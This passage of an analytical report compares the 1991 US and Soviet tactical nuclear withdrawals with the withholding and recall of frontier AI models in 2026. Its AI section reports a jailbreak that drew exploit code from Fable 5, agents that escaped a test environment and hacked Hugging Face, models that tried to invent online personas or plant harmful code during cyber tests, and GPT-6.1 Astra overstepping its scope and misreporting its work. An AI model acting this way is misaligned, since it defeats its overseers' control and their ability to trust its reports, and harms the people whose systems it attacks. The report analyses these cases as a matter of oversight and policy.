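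Congress overruled the administration and made the missile a formal programme. In July 2025 it provided $2 billion for the missile and $400 million for the warhead, and a later defence law requires the Pentagon to deliver a first batch for limited deployment by September 2032. Full service is due two years later. Kristensen and colleagues report that the warhead will be a modified version of an existing design, and that the total American stockpile may grow as a result.

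In December 2025 Trump announced a new class of battleships and confirmed that they would carry the missile. Surface ships have not carried nuclear weapons since the early 1990s. Bush's pledge allowed for their return, and no treaty prevents it. Yet the return will take at least 14 years from proposal to first deployment, because the United States dismantled the Tomahawk's warheads and the Navy fell out of practice at handling such weapons. In 1991, when the old missiles were still in storage, Pentagon officials expected it to take only a few days or weeks.

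American nuclear bombs may already have returned to Britain. *NATO Nuclear Posture Moving North* (McDowall and Kristensen, 2026) uses satellite images to show new security fencing around 22 aircraft shelters at Lakenheath, an American air base in eastern England. Unusual transport flights in 2025 led to headlines that bombs had arrived, but the security works were still unfinished in November 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists considers the question open. If the bombs are there, the United States probably has about 120 in Europe.

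Britain also plans to buy 12 American F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear mission from the nearby base at Marham in the mid-2030s. As recently as 2021, NATO's secretary-general said there were no plans to station nuclear weapons in any more countries. By July 2026 the alliance was considering more American nuclear weapons in Europe, according to a German newspaper report cited in iPress' *США можуть збільшити ядерну присутність у Європі*.

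In 2023 an American ballistic missile submarine also brought nuclear weapons back to South Korea for the first time since 1991. It carried strategic weapons and soon left, so the visit did not restore the old deployment, but Washington evidently no longer thought it important to keep nuclear weapons out of the country.

### Restraint without a treaty

The withdrawals largely removed the fear that warheads would escape from a collapsing state, so that fear could not restrain anyone for long. By 1993 there was one nuclear government in Moscow, and by the 2000s it was firmly in control. After that, the United States and Russia judged tactical weapons by their military and political uses. Russia wanted them as a counterweight to NATO, which in turn wanted a visible response to the invasions of Ukraine in 2014 and 2022.

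The weapons that have come back are accurate missiles and aircraft bombs, which these governments still see a use for. Neither side appears to have brought back nuclear artillery. The State Department's 2024 list of Russian tactical weapons includes bombs, torpedoes, mines and several kinds of missile, but no shells. The pledges have therefore lasted best for weapons that the armed forces had lost interest in and that were destroyed, leaving none in storage to redeploy.

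A treaty would have made the reversals harder to hide and perhaps more damaging to the government responsible. Either government could abandon the 1991 pledges without telling the other. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on strategic weapons, the two countries carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Researchers could use the published totals to estimate each side's strategic forces fairly closely, but they have no similar totals for tactical weapons.

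But treaties have not proved permanent either. The INF Treaty of 1987 had strict inspections, yet it collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile. New START expired in February 2026 with no successor, after the United States rejected Russia's offer to keep to its central limits for another year. The informal pledges of 1991 have in part outlived both treaties, so the lack of a legal obligation cannot be the whole reason some weapons came back. Relations between the two countries have worsened so much that both formal and informal promises have been broken.

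The lack of a treaty mattered more when later presidents tried to repeat the method. In 2001 George W. Bush offered Putin deep cuts in strategic weapons without a formal agreement, citing his father's initiatives as the model. Putin agreed to the cuts but insisted on a treaty, and they settled on a very short one. In 2013 Barack Obama proposed reducing strategic warheads by about a third through a joint declaration, and Russia refused unless the talks also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. Both times, Russia could hold out for better terms because it did not fear losing control of its warheads during a delay.

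## How much did fear of losing custody explain?

Fear of losing custody explains why the Soviet military moved warheads out of rebellious regions before 1991, and much of Russia's hurry to empty the Ukrainian depots in 1992. It explains far less about the American withdrawals, because reliable American troops guarded the weapons that Bush gave up. The three rival explanations are that the weapons had lost their military use, that allies and budgets had made them hard to keep, and that leaders wanted to send a political signal.

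All four motives were present in the autumn of 1991, so that episode alone cannot show which mattered most. It helps to compare the 1991 withdrawals with weapons that stayed where they were, and with the warheads the Soviet Union removed from Cuba in 1962.

### The cases compared

The entries for risk and military value in this table are judgements from the evidence, not measurements.

| Owner | Weapon | Risk of losing custody | Remaining military value | Available substitute | Outcome | Reversible? |
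|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Tactical warheads in Cuba, 1962 | High if Cuba received them | High for defending Cuba | Conventional arms | Shipped home | Only by another secret voyage |
| Soviet Union | Warheads in Eastern Europe, 1989–91 | Moderate | Low once the army was leaving | Warheads at home | Moved home | Until the troops left |
| Soviet Union | Warheads in the Caucasus, the Baltic republics and Central Asia, 1989–91 | High in the Caucasus, less certain elsewhere | Moderate | The same warheads, stored in Russia | Moved to Russia | Yes, until independence |
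| Soviet Union, then Russia | Tactical warheads in Ukraine and Belarus, 1992 | High | Low for the army, higher for aircraft | Warheads in Russia | Moved to Russia, many later destroyed | Not without the new states' consent |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | Strategic missiles in Ukraine, 1992 | Low for theft, high for a Ukrainian takeover | High | Missiles in Russia | Left in place at first | Does not apply |
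| Soviet Union, then Russia | Naval weapons, 1991 | Low in port, higher at sea | High | None as good | Stored, some destroyed | Yes |
| United States | Artillery shells and Lance warheads, 1991 | Very low | Low | Accurate conventional weapons | Destroyed | No |
| United States | Naval bombs and Tomahawks, 1991 | Very low | Low to moderate | Conventional Tomahawks, long-range nuclear forces | Mostly stored | Yes, while the weapons and trained crews lasted |
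| United States | Aircraft bombs in Europe, since 1991 | Low, with a scare at Incirlik in 2016 | Low | Aircraft and missiles based elsewhere | Cut to about 100 | Yes |

The United States withdrew nuclear weapons from ships and South Korean depots when nobody doubted their guards. It also kept bombs at Incirlik, in Turkey, after the 2016 coup attempt gave it some reason to fear losing custody of them.

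### The early Soviet removals

A military that fears losing custody of its weapons should empty the depots at greatest risk first, whatever kinds of warhead they hold, and should want to keep the warheads. A military that no longer wants a type of weapon should retire it everywhere, including in stable places. If the aim is to reduce the burden of keeping the weapons, the military should remove them from the hosts that object most or the units that find them most burdensome. A leader who withdraws weapons to send a signal has to let somebody know about it.

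The removals from the Caucasus fit the custody explanation best. By the summer of 1990 the Soviet military had apparently emptied its depots in Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia, while thousands of similar warheads stayed in Ukraine and Belarus. The change in Soviet doctrine had mostly reduced the value of weapons meant for an offensive into Western Europe, so a military clearing out useless warheads would probably have started in Ukraine and Belarus. The Soviet military also kept the warheads it moved, and Moscow denied moving them, which rules out the removals being a public signal. Closing depots would have saved some money, but that does not explain why the military removed warheads from the Caucasus at least a year before it removed them from Central Asia.

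Apart from fear of losing custody, the earthquake in Armenia is the best explanation for withdrawing warheads from that region. It would also have been a reason to move warheads out of weak buildings, but it hardly explains moving them out of the Baltic republics.

Eastern Europe is a poor test, because the army was going home anyway and all the explanations lead to the same result.

Ukraine in 1992 is a better comparison, since it had both tactical and strategic weapons. The tactical weapons were gone by May, but the strategic ones stayed. Budjeryn counts 176 missiles with 1,240 warheads, and 44 bombers with about 600 cruise missiles. A commentary from Harvard's Belfer Center criticized Russia and the United States for concentrating on tactical weapons while appearing content to leave the strategic ones. The commentary treated this as an oversight, but it makes sense if the main worry was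 theft, because shells were far more vulnerable to theft than missiles in silos.

The military commanders evidently cared more about whose orders the missile crews obeyed than about which country the missiles were in, which also supports this reading. According to Budjeryn, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the last Soviet defence minister, wanted to preserve a common defence area across the former Soviet Union. Under that arrangement, nuclear weapons could have stayed outside Russia as long as Moscow controlled them.

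But part of the difference arose because the strategic weapons were harder to remove. Crews can load shells onto a train in an afternoon, while emptying a silo takes heavy equipment and much longer. The strategic weapons were also subject to START I, and in May 1992 diplomats were still settling which states would be parties to it. Russia would probably have taken the tactical weapons first even if it had been equally worried about both.

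These cases suggest that fear of losing custody moved roughly 4,700 warheads, or 22 to 31 per cent of the Soviet tactical arsenal, which NTI puts at 15,000 to 21,700 warheads in 1991. The Arms Control Association counted more than 2,000 tactical warheads in the outlying republics before the upheavals, and Budjeryn's figures for Ukraine and Belarus add about 2,700. The estimate leaves out Kazakhstan, which has no good figure, and includes some warheads that Moscow wanted partly for status, since Russian officials were determined that Russia should be the Soviet Union's only nuclear heir. It also counts only warheads that moved, so it doesn't cover the decision to destroy the army's warheads, which depended on their military use as well as on the fear.

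### The American withdrawals

Fear of losing custody poorly explains which weapons the US Navy took ashore. The Navy left its ballistic missile submarines armed and removed the tactical weapons it found a nuisance and had little use for. Some of the pressure to remove them began years before the coup. Scowcroft had argued for eliminating nuclear cruise missiles from ships since the mid-1980s, according to NTI, and the National Security Archive traces the naval part of Bush's plan to a proposal Gorbachev made at the Malta summit in 1989. American guards were as reliable in 1991 as they had been in 1989, so some other change must explain why the US removed the weapons in 1991.

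The artillery shells have a similar history. The Cipher Brief's *Remembering Brent Scowcroft's Accomplishments on Arms Control* quotes Scowcroft saying that the short-range weapons became "a tremendous problem" when the Cold War order began to collapse in 1989. Paul Wolfowitz, the Pentagon's policy chief, strongly opposed Powell's proposal to scrap the shells, according to NTI. So there were good military and diplomatic reasons to withdraw the shells before August 1991, but they had not been enough.

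The coup explains the timing much better than it explains the choice of weapons. In July 1990 Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, had already listed "the loss of control over nuclear weapons" among the possible results of a Soviet break-up in a top secret cable, 19FortyFive reports. Washington made no unilateral offer until Bush's speech fourteen months later, just over five weeks after the coup collapsed. During the coup, according to NTI, American intelligence had noticed "anomalies" in the Soviet strategic rocket forces and could not be sure who controlled the arsenal.

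Some critics dispute that the weapons had lost their value. In a 2025 case study published by the National Institute for Public Policy, Matthew Costlow lists the initiatives among arms control measures that harmed extended deterrence, the promise to protect allies with American nuclear weapons. This criticism is more convincing for the Tomahawk than for an artillery shell with a range of 30 kilometres, because Washington kept the Tomahawk in storage for almost twenty years and now wants to replace it. American officials usually kept the weapons they thought still had some value.

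### The bombs that stayed

The American bombs in Europe are the hardest to explain by fear of losing custody. If Washington had withdrawn its weapons according to that risk, the bombs at Incirlik would have left first, by July 2016 at the latest. At least 20 are probably still there. Loss of military usefulness doesn't explain this either, since Washington would then have withdrawn almost all its bombs from Europe in the 1990s.

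Allied wishes best explain why the bombs stayed, though they had the opposite effect on the artillery shells. German opposition helped get the shells withdrawn, but nearly twenty years later the German chancellor's security adviser argued against withdrawing the bombs unilaterally. Because allied wishes could explain either outcome, the explanation needs separate evidence of what the allies wanted. That evidence exists in both cases. The Germans had objected to the shells before Bush decided to withdraw them, and NATO had said it wanted to keep some bombs.

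Washington could address the scare at Incirlik with fences and reinforcements, because its own airmen controlled the vaults. The Soviet command had less reason to trust its guards in the republics, some of whom might sympathise with a crowd outside the depot.

### The political signal

Bush certainly wanted to send a signal. He announced the cuts on television, and some analysts think signaling was the main purpose. NTI cites George Lewis and Andrea Gabbitas, who argue that the American initiative was meant more to get Moscow to cut its own tactical weapons than to announce changes in American forces.

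If they are right, the signalling explanation does not really compete with the custody one. Bush signalled partly because he feared the Soviets would lose custody of their warheads, and he had no other quick way to influence their depots. The two explanations are easier to separate in other parts of the package. Bush also wanted to get ahead of Congress on the defence budget, and he would have wanted that even if every Soviet warhead had been safe.

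Fuhrmann and Early (2008), in *Following START*, made the most systematic attempt to test explanations for the American decision. They derived predictions from five theories of foreign policy and compared them with what happened. The theories included realism, which explains policy by states' pursuit of power and security, and the bureaucratic politics model, which explains it by bargaining between government departments. The predictions of prospect theory, which holds that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, fit best. Fuhrmann and Early also concluded that no explanation of the initiatives is complete without considering Bush himself.

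This fits the evidence that Bush asked for something bolder than his Pentagon had first offered. It also means that another president with the same intelligence reports might have opened negotiations instead. But the American steps varied in risk. Standing down the bombers and cutting weapons without verification were real gambles, while scrapping shells that the Joint Chiefs no longer wanted carried little risk and can be explained without a special theory of risk-taking.

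### Fear for one's own weapons and for a rival's

Washington and Moscow worried about the same Soviet warhead depots, but only the Soviet military could send a train to empty them. Histories of the initiatives nonetheless often describe a single fear about Soviet warheads. Sokov and Potter, for example, write that Moscow's reasons for responding "corresponded closely to those in Washington".

That difference led to different kinds of action. The Soviet General Staff could deal with the danger to its own weapons by itself, in secret, and without destroying any. The US government was worried about Soviet weapons, so it could only try to persuade Moscow to act. It had to do this publicly and offer something in return, so it gave up American weapons that were already secure.

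How much the United States would offer depended on what it could spare. Fear that the Soviets would lose custody of their weapons was enough to make it destroy unwanted shells faster, but not enough to make it trade Tomahawks that the Pentagon's civilian officials still valued for a bigger Soviet naval cut.

The American offer helped the Soviet military carry out removals it already wanted to make. Budjeryn argues that the initiatives gave open political support to the withdrawals, which the breakaway republics might otherwise have resisted. Once the removals were part of an exchange with Washington, they looked less like Moscow disarming its neighbours.

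The National Security Archive goes further, arguing that without the exchange between Bush and Gorbachev, hundreds if not thousands of warheads would have been in more than a dozen republics when the Soviet Union ended. This is wrong in two ways. The military had already removed the warheads from most of the outlying republics by the autumn of 1991. Thousands of warheads were still outside Russia, mainly in Ukraine, when the Soviet Union ended, despite the pledges.

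NTI claims nearly the opposite, that many of the worries after the coup turned out to be exaggerated because the Soviet military had already withdrawn its tactical weapons from the republics that had no strategic weapons. But the military had withdrawn them largely because it shared those worries. By September 1991, Washington's fears were out of date for the Caucasus but not for Ukraine.

Moving warheads to Russia did not fully relieve American fears either. Budjeryn notes that Western concern about loose weapons and materials extended to Russia, and the Director of Central Intelligence thought that Soviet leaders might be somewhat concerned about warheads there too. Moscow could regard a shell as safe once it reached a Russian depot, but Washington still had reason to worry because the depots were crowded and Russia was in an economic crisis.

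### Scowcroft, Cheney and a divided arsenal

Two of the president's senior advisers did not want the Soviet arsenal to stay in one piece, as they should have if everyone in Washington had feared any loss of central control. At the National Security Council meeting of 5 September 1991, Cheney argued that "the voluntary breakup of the Soviet Union is in our interest". Baker replied by reminding him of the bloodshed in Yugoslavia, according to the National Security Archive.

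More surprisingly, Scowcroft recalled seeing a "positive benefit" in the division of command over Soviet strategic weapons among several republics, because it would reduce the size of any attack on the United States. He thought this benefit was "well worth the deterioration of unified control over the weapons". Spring, writing in 1991 for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, also complained that Western leaders were letting nuclear fears blind them to the advantages of a Soviet break-up, but he still wanted the strategic arsenal under a single command.

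These views count against the custody explanation less than they first seem to. Blair (1992) distinguished the danger that Soviet successor states could fight over who owned the weapons from the danger that operational control could break down whichever state inherited them. Scowcroft was willing to accept several owners of strategic missiles, but he did not say he would accept a loss of control over nuclear artillery shells. At the same meeting, he suggested getting rid of all tactical weapons except those delivered by aircraft. Cheney's position is also consistent with the custody explanation, because someone who hoped the Soviet Union would break up had even more reason to want its small warheads gathered in first.

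Their views do weaken one common account of American motives. Koch thought that the prospect of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inheriting weapons may have mattered even more to Washington than the state of Soviet command. That was probably true of Baker's State Department, which wanted to protect the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A conference in 1995 would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely, and new nuclear states would have made that harder. It can hardly have been true of Scowcroft in early September, when he saw some good in the republics inheriting weapons. The State Department's own intelligence bureau was also fairly relaxed about it. According to Budjeryn, it thought war between Russia and Ukraine highly unlikely even if the republics took control of their weapons.

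So the administration agreed on the danger of stolen or stray warheads, but its members disagreed about new nuclear states until Baker's view became policy that autumn. The shared fear of theft helps explain why Bush could get agreement on tactical weapons in three weeks.

### The Soviet warheads in Cuba, 1962

Moscow had faced a similar choice almost thirty years earlier. After Nikita Khrushchev promised on 28 October 1962 to withdraw his missiles from Cuba, 98 tactical warheads remained on the island. The National Security Archive (2013) lists 80 for short-range cruise missiles, 12 for Luna rockets and 6 bombs for Il-28 aircraft. Washington did not know they were there, and the bargain between Khrushchev and John F. Kennedy did not mention them.

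Moscow had weak control over the use of these weapons. Soviet commanders in Cuba needed codes from Moscow to launch the longer-range missiles, as far as anyone knows, but they could physically fire the tactical weapons. On 27 October Moscow sent a cable strictly forbidding them to do so without its order.

At first the Soviet leadership meant to leave the warheads in Cuba and later give them to the Cubans. Anastas Mikoyan, the deputy prime minister, went to Havana to repair relations with Fidel Castro. On 8 November he proposed to his colleagues that Soviet specialists train the Cubans to operate all the remaining weapons and then gradually hand them over, and Moscow approved this the next day. On 11 November Khrushchev wrote to Mikoyan that nobody was thinking of removing the weapons, according to the National Security Archive (2012).

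Castro's behaviour changed Mikoyan's mind. Castro refused all inspections, said his people were ready to "die beautifully", and ordered his forces to shoot at low-flying American aircraft. On 20 November he told his UN representative to refer to the tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba's possession. Just after midnight on 22 November Mikoyan advised Moscow to take the warheads back, and Moscow approved that morning.

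Mikoyan told Castro the same day, in a four-hour conversation. Castro pleaded to keep the weapons, pointing out that the Americans knew nothing about them, and suggested hiding them in caves. Mikoyan said that a Soviet law forbade the transfer of nuclear weapons to other countries, though no such law existed. When Castro asked when Moscow would repeal it, Mikoyan answered, "We will see." The warheads left for the Soviet Union on 1 December in a cargo ship, and American intelligence did not know what it was carrying.

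None of the three rival explanations fits this withdrawal:

- The weapons were still useful. They were the strongest defence against an American landing, and Mikoyan agreed with Castro that the Luna's warhead was quite powerful despite its short range, according to a record published by the National Security Archive.
- The ally wanted to keep them, and there is no sign that their cost troubled anyone.
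- The withdrawal was secret, so it sent no signal to Washington.

American pressure explains only a small part of it. Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw the Il-28 bombers, which left their six bombs without aircraft to carry them, but Washington had made no demands about the other 92 warheads.

The case doesn't isolate the fear of losing custody, however, because Mikoyan was also afraid that the Americans would discover the warheads. That could have started a new crisis even if Soviet troops were still guarding them. The two fears were connected, because Castro was about to reveal the weapons himself. The loss of custody that Moscow feared in 1962 was also a transfer it had promised to make, not a theft or a mutiny, and canceling a transfer is much easier than recovering a stolen warhead.

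The Archive credits Mikoyan with the final resolution of the crisis, but this calls for some caution because many of the documents came from his son, who had been his secretary. Whoever deserves the credit, the cables show the reversal between 11 and 22 November.

The National Security Archive concludes that Cuba would have kept the weapons if it had been more obedient. Russia's current arrangement with Belarus is consistent with this, though even there Russia seems to have kept custody of any warheads.

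### When the fear led to withdrawal

Several cases support each of these conditions:

- The owner feared for its own weapons while the guards still obeyed it. This was true in the Caucasus in 1990, in Ukraine in 1992 and in Cuba in 1962. A government that waits until the guards have changed sides can no longer order a withdrawal.
- The owner could take the weapons somewhere safer and keep them. In all three cases the warheads went to depots under Moscow's control, so the military lost a forward position and kept its arsenal.
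- The owner promised to destroy a whole class of weapons only when it also had little use for them. The United States scrapped its shells and stored its Tomahawks. Gorbachev promised to destroy all the army's warheads but only some of the navy's.

The evidence that sudden shocks prompt withdrawals is mixed. The coup in Moscow clearly hurried Bush, and Castro's message to the United Nations hurried Mikoyan. But Russian generals disagree about whether the warheads left the Caucasus before or after the worst violence there, and the coup attempt in Turkey led to no known evacuation of the weapons at Incirlik.

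Other conditions rest on a single case or comparison:

- Weapons that were easy to steal left before weapons that were not. The evidence is the contrast between tactical and strategic weapons in Ukraine, where the strategic ones were also slower to remove.
- A state that feared for a rival's weapons gave up some of its own, but only those it could easily spare. Only the United States did this, in the autumn of 1991.
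- A state left its weapons in a doubtful place because removing them would have insulted an ally. Incirlik is the one example, and Washington has never confirmed that this was the reason. Cuba points the other way, since Moscow badly needed Castro's friendship and took the warheads anyway. The Turkish government, unlike Castro, had not claimed the weapons as its own.

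## AI models that were withheld or withdrawn in 2026

In 2026 two AI companies and the US government held back or withdrew several of the most capable AI models because they feared what people might do with the models, or what the models might do by themselves. Only some of these fears resemble the fear of losing custody of warheads, and the models were all much easier to recall than nuclear artillery shells.

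| Model | Who held it back | Main fear | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, April | Anthropic | Misuse by hackers | A public version with safeguards came out in June |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Commerce Department | Foreign military use, weak safeguards | Fable 5 returned after 19 days |
| GPT-5.6, June | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Misuse by hackers and spies | General release 13 days after a limited one |
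| GPT-6 Astra, August | OpenAI | Hacking by users or by the model itself | Release about four weeks later |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | The model's own conduct | Not released, but a later model followed in November |

### The June withdrawal

Anthropic, an American AI company, released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Anthropic said Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only selected organisations could use it, to defend computer systems. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to the public. Anthropic had shared an earlier Mythos model with only a few partners in April, according to The Information.

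At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required an export licence to give any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

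The government gave several explanations for the order. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models (Reuters, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in handling concerns about Fable 5 (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026).

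The jailbreak was probably the trigger, but it was modest. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government offered little evidence against it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick's letter did not explain which military uses the models made possible. Members of Congress wrote to the department asking for the factual basis of its finding (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

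Officials also had a quarrel with Anthropic, which had refused earlier in the year to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government had then put the company on a national security blacklist. Retaliation may have made the order harsher, but it does not explain why the government also asked OpenAI, which had signed its own Pentagon contract, to limit its next model.

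The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and this classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic had also promised the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards. Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

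Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards, and foreigners at approved organisations could use it. The Commerce Department therefore seems to have worried more about unvetted users than about nationality.

### GPT-5.6 and the question of licensing

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. It called for a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, and it stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. By October, however, Conner (2026) was calling the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. He had argued this at length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), writing that no single step created a licensing regime but that the steps together amounted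 to one.

In one of those steps, two White House offices asked OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to release its GPT-5.6 family of models at first only to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards, which implies that they mainly feared misuse.

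OpenAI agreed reluctantly. It began a preview with around 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. It also reported that Sol, the strongest of the models, found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack on its own.

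After further tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the talks with officials as a "collaborative back and forth", Fortune (2026) reported. A White House official denied that the government had cleared the release, saying "No such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

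That was formally true, but Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route. OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its two best products overnight, so it had good reason to treat a request as an order. Conner's description is a fair account of the effect. It is unclear what a model must do to pass, because the government had still not published its framework in October.

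### Why a hosted model is easy to recall

Anthropic could withdraw its models the same day because its customers never had the model weights, the learned numbers that anyone with a copy could use to run the model. A user of Fable 5 sends a request over the internet and receives only an answer. The weights stayed on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, so the company only had to stop answering requests. The American nuclear withdrawals took months because crews had to collect each weapon.

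The order's legal basis was also weaker because nothing was physically transferred. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to control emerging technologies, which the department had never used, and a rule against exports that foreign military intelligence might obtain. Export control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not cover remote access.

According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the government would probably reply that access can amount to a transfer because of distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay says this argument would probably fail. The same rules let companies share a program's machine-readable form with foreigners inside the United States, even though a determined engineer could reconstruct the source code from it.

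Restoring a hosted model is almost as easy as withdrawing it. The June withdrawal destroyed nothing and left no lasting obstacle to the models' return. Fable 5 was back one day after the government lifted the controls, whereas the US Navy needs years to get a nuclear cruise missile back to sea. The withdrawal worked only because Anthropic had kept the weights private. Developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

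### OpenAI's Astra models

In August OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra without any known government order. It told Axios that it "cannot rule out" that the model had "critical" cyber capabilities (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). By OpenAI's definition, such a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

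OpenAI had reason to worry about its models as well as their users, because its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but the company paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences, Deepa Seetharaman of Reuters reported.

Other models had also acted without authorization. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions during cyber tests. In some of them a model tried to invent online personas or to slip harmful code into open-source software. Two of the 19 involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest came from Mythos 5. Customers were already using both models by then, and neither company seems to have withdrawn its model because of these findings.

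For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI strengthened both custody and use control. OpenAI says it isolated its development systems more strictly, encrypted saved copies of the model and monitored everything the model did. Before staff could use the model, it also had to pass an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Axios reported that the release began in early September with a limited group and that paying customers were to follow within days (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI limited the most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers.

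OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

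These faults mattered more because OpenAI expected the model to be much better at working without human help, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Someone who leaves an agent to work alone for hours relies on it to stay on task and report honestly afterwards.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. OpenAI has not reversed the decision. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and said that month in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. The sacrifice was fairly small because customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which was only weeks old, and got a newer model within about two months.

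### Anthropic's dropped commitments

In February 2026, before any of these cases, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause AI development. It argued that if it paused alone, developers with weaker safeguards would carry on and set the pace. In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories objected that Anthropic was warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The Center also cited the dropped commitments.

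The OpenAI cases do not refute Anthropic's argument, because shelving one model or pausing for two weeks is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than halting development while its rivals continue. Similarly, the weapons Bush acted on without waiting for Moscow were mainly ones he could spare. But the critics have a point about reliability. Anthropic still chose restraint in April when it kept Mythos from the public, but outsiders now had less to hold it to if it chose differently next time.

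### Which fears resemble loss of custody

Nobody is known to have lost custody of Fable 5 or Mythos 5. A jailbreak defeats use control but not custody, like picking the lock on a warhead that is still in its depot. This helps explain why a better classifier could settle the dispute. If rebels had taken a Soviet depot, better locks would only have delayed their use of the warheads.

Lutnick's fear of foreign military intelligence comes closer, because it was about a hostile state benefiting from the system. But a spy with a Fable 5 account could use the model only until Anthropic closed the account. The equivalent of a stolen shell would be a stolen copy of the weights, which a thief could keep running. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that when Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return, he wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion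 risks", a phrase too vague to show whether officials had theft in mind.

The fear about GPT-6.1 Astra has no exact nuclear equivalent, since a shell cannot act on its own. The closest comparison is with a crew that might fire an unlocked torpedo without permission. An AI agent is in some ways both the weapon and the crew, so testing its alignment is a little like vetting the guards at a depot. OpenAI tested Astra's alignment before release, when it could still keep the model from all customers. Of these cases, the agents that hacked Hugging Face came closest to the loss that Moscow feared in 1990, because they had already acted outside their operator's control.

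## Could fear of losing control restrain dispersed AI?

Anthropic and OpenAI could withdraw or withhold their models in 2026 because they had kept the weights private. A company can't recall a model whose weights have been published or stolen, and an army can't recall drones that choose their own targets and no longer respond to radio commands. Such models and drones are the closest AI equivalent to nuclear shells scattered across a collapsing state.

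Researchers have compared AI with nuclear weapons for years, usually focusing on treaties, inspections and networks of experts. The comparison with the 1991 withdrawals and the fear of losing custody is this report's extension of that research, not a finding from it.

### What custody means for an AI model

A warhead can be in only one place, so if it is in the depot, nobody else has it. Model weights are a file, and someone can take a copy while leaving the original where it was. A developer therefore has custody of the weights only while every copy is on computers run by people who obey the developer.

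Use control of an AI model includes training it to refuse some tasks, screening requests with classifiers, and limiting the files and accounts an agent can reach. Different parties can have custody and use control. For example, a company may hold the weights while thousands of customers decide what the agents built on them can access.

| Situation | Who could still stop the system | What the owner can call back |
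|---|---|---|
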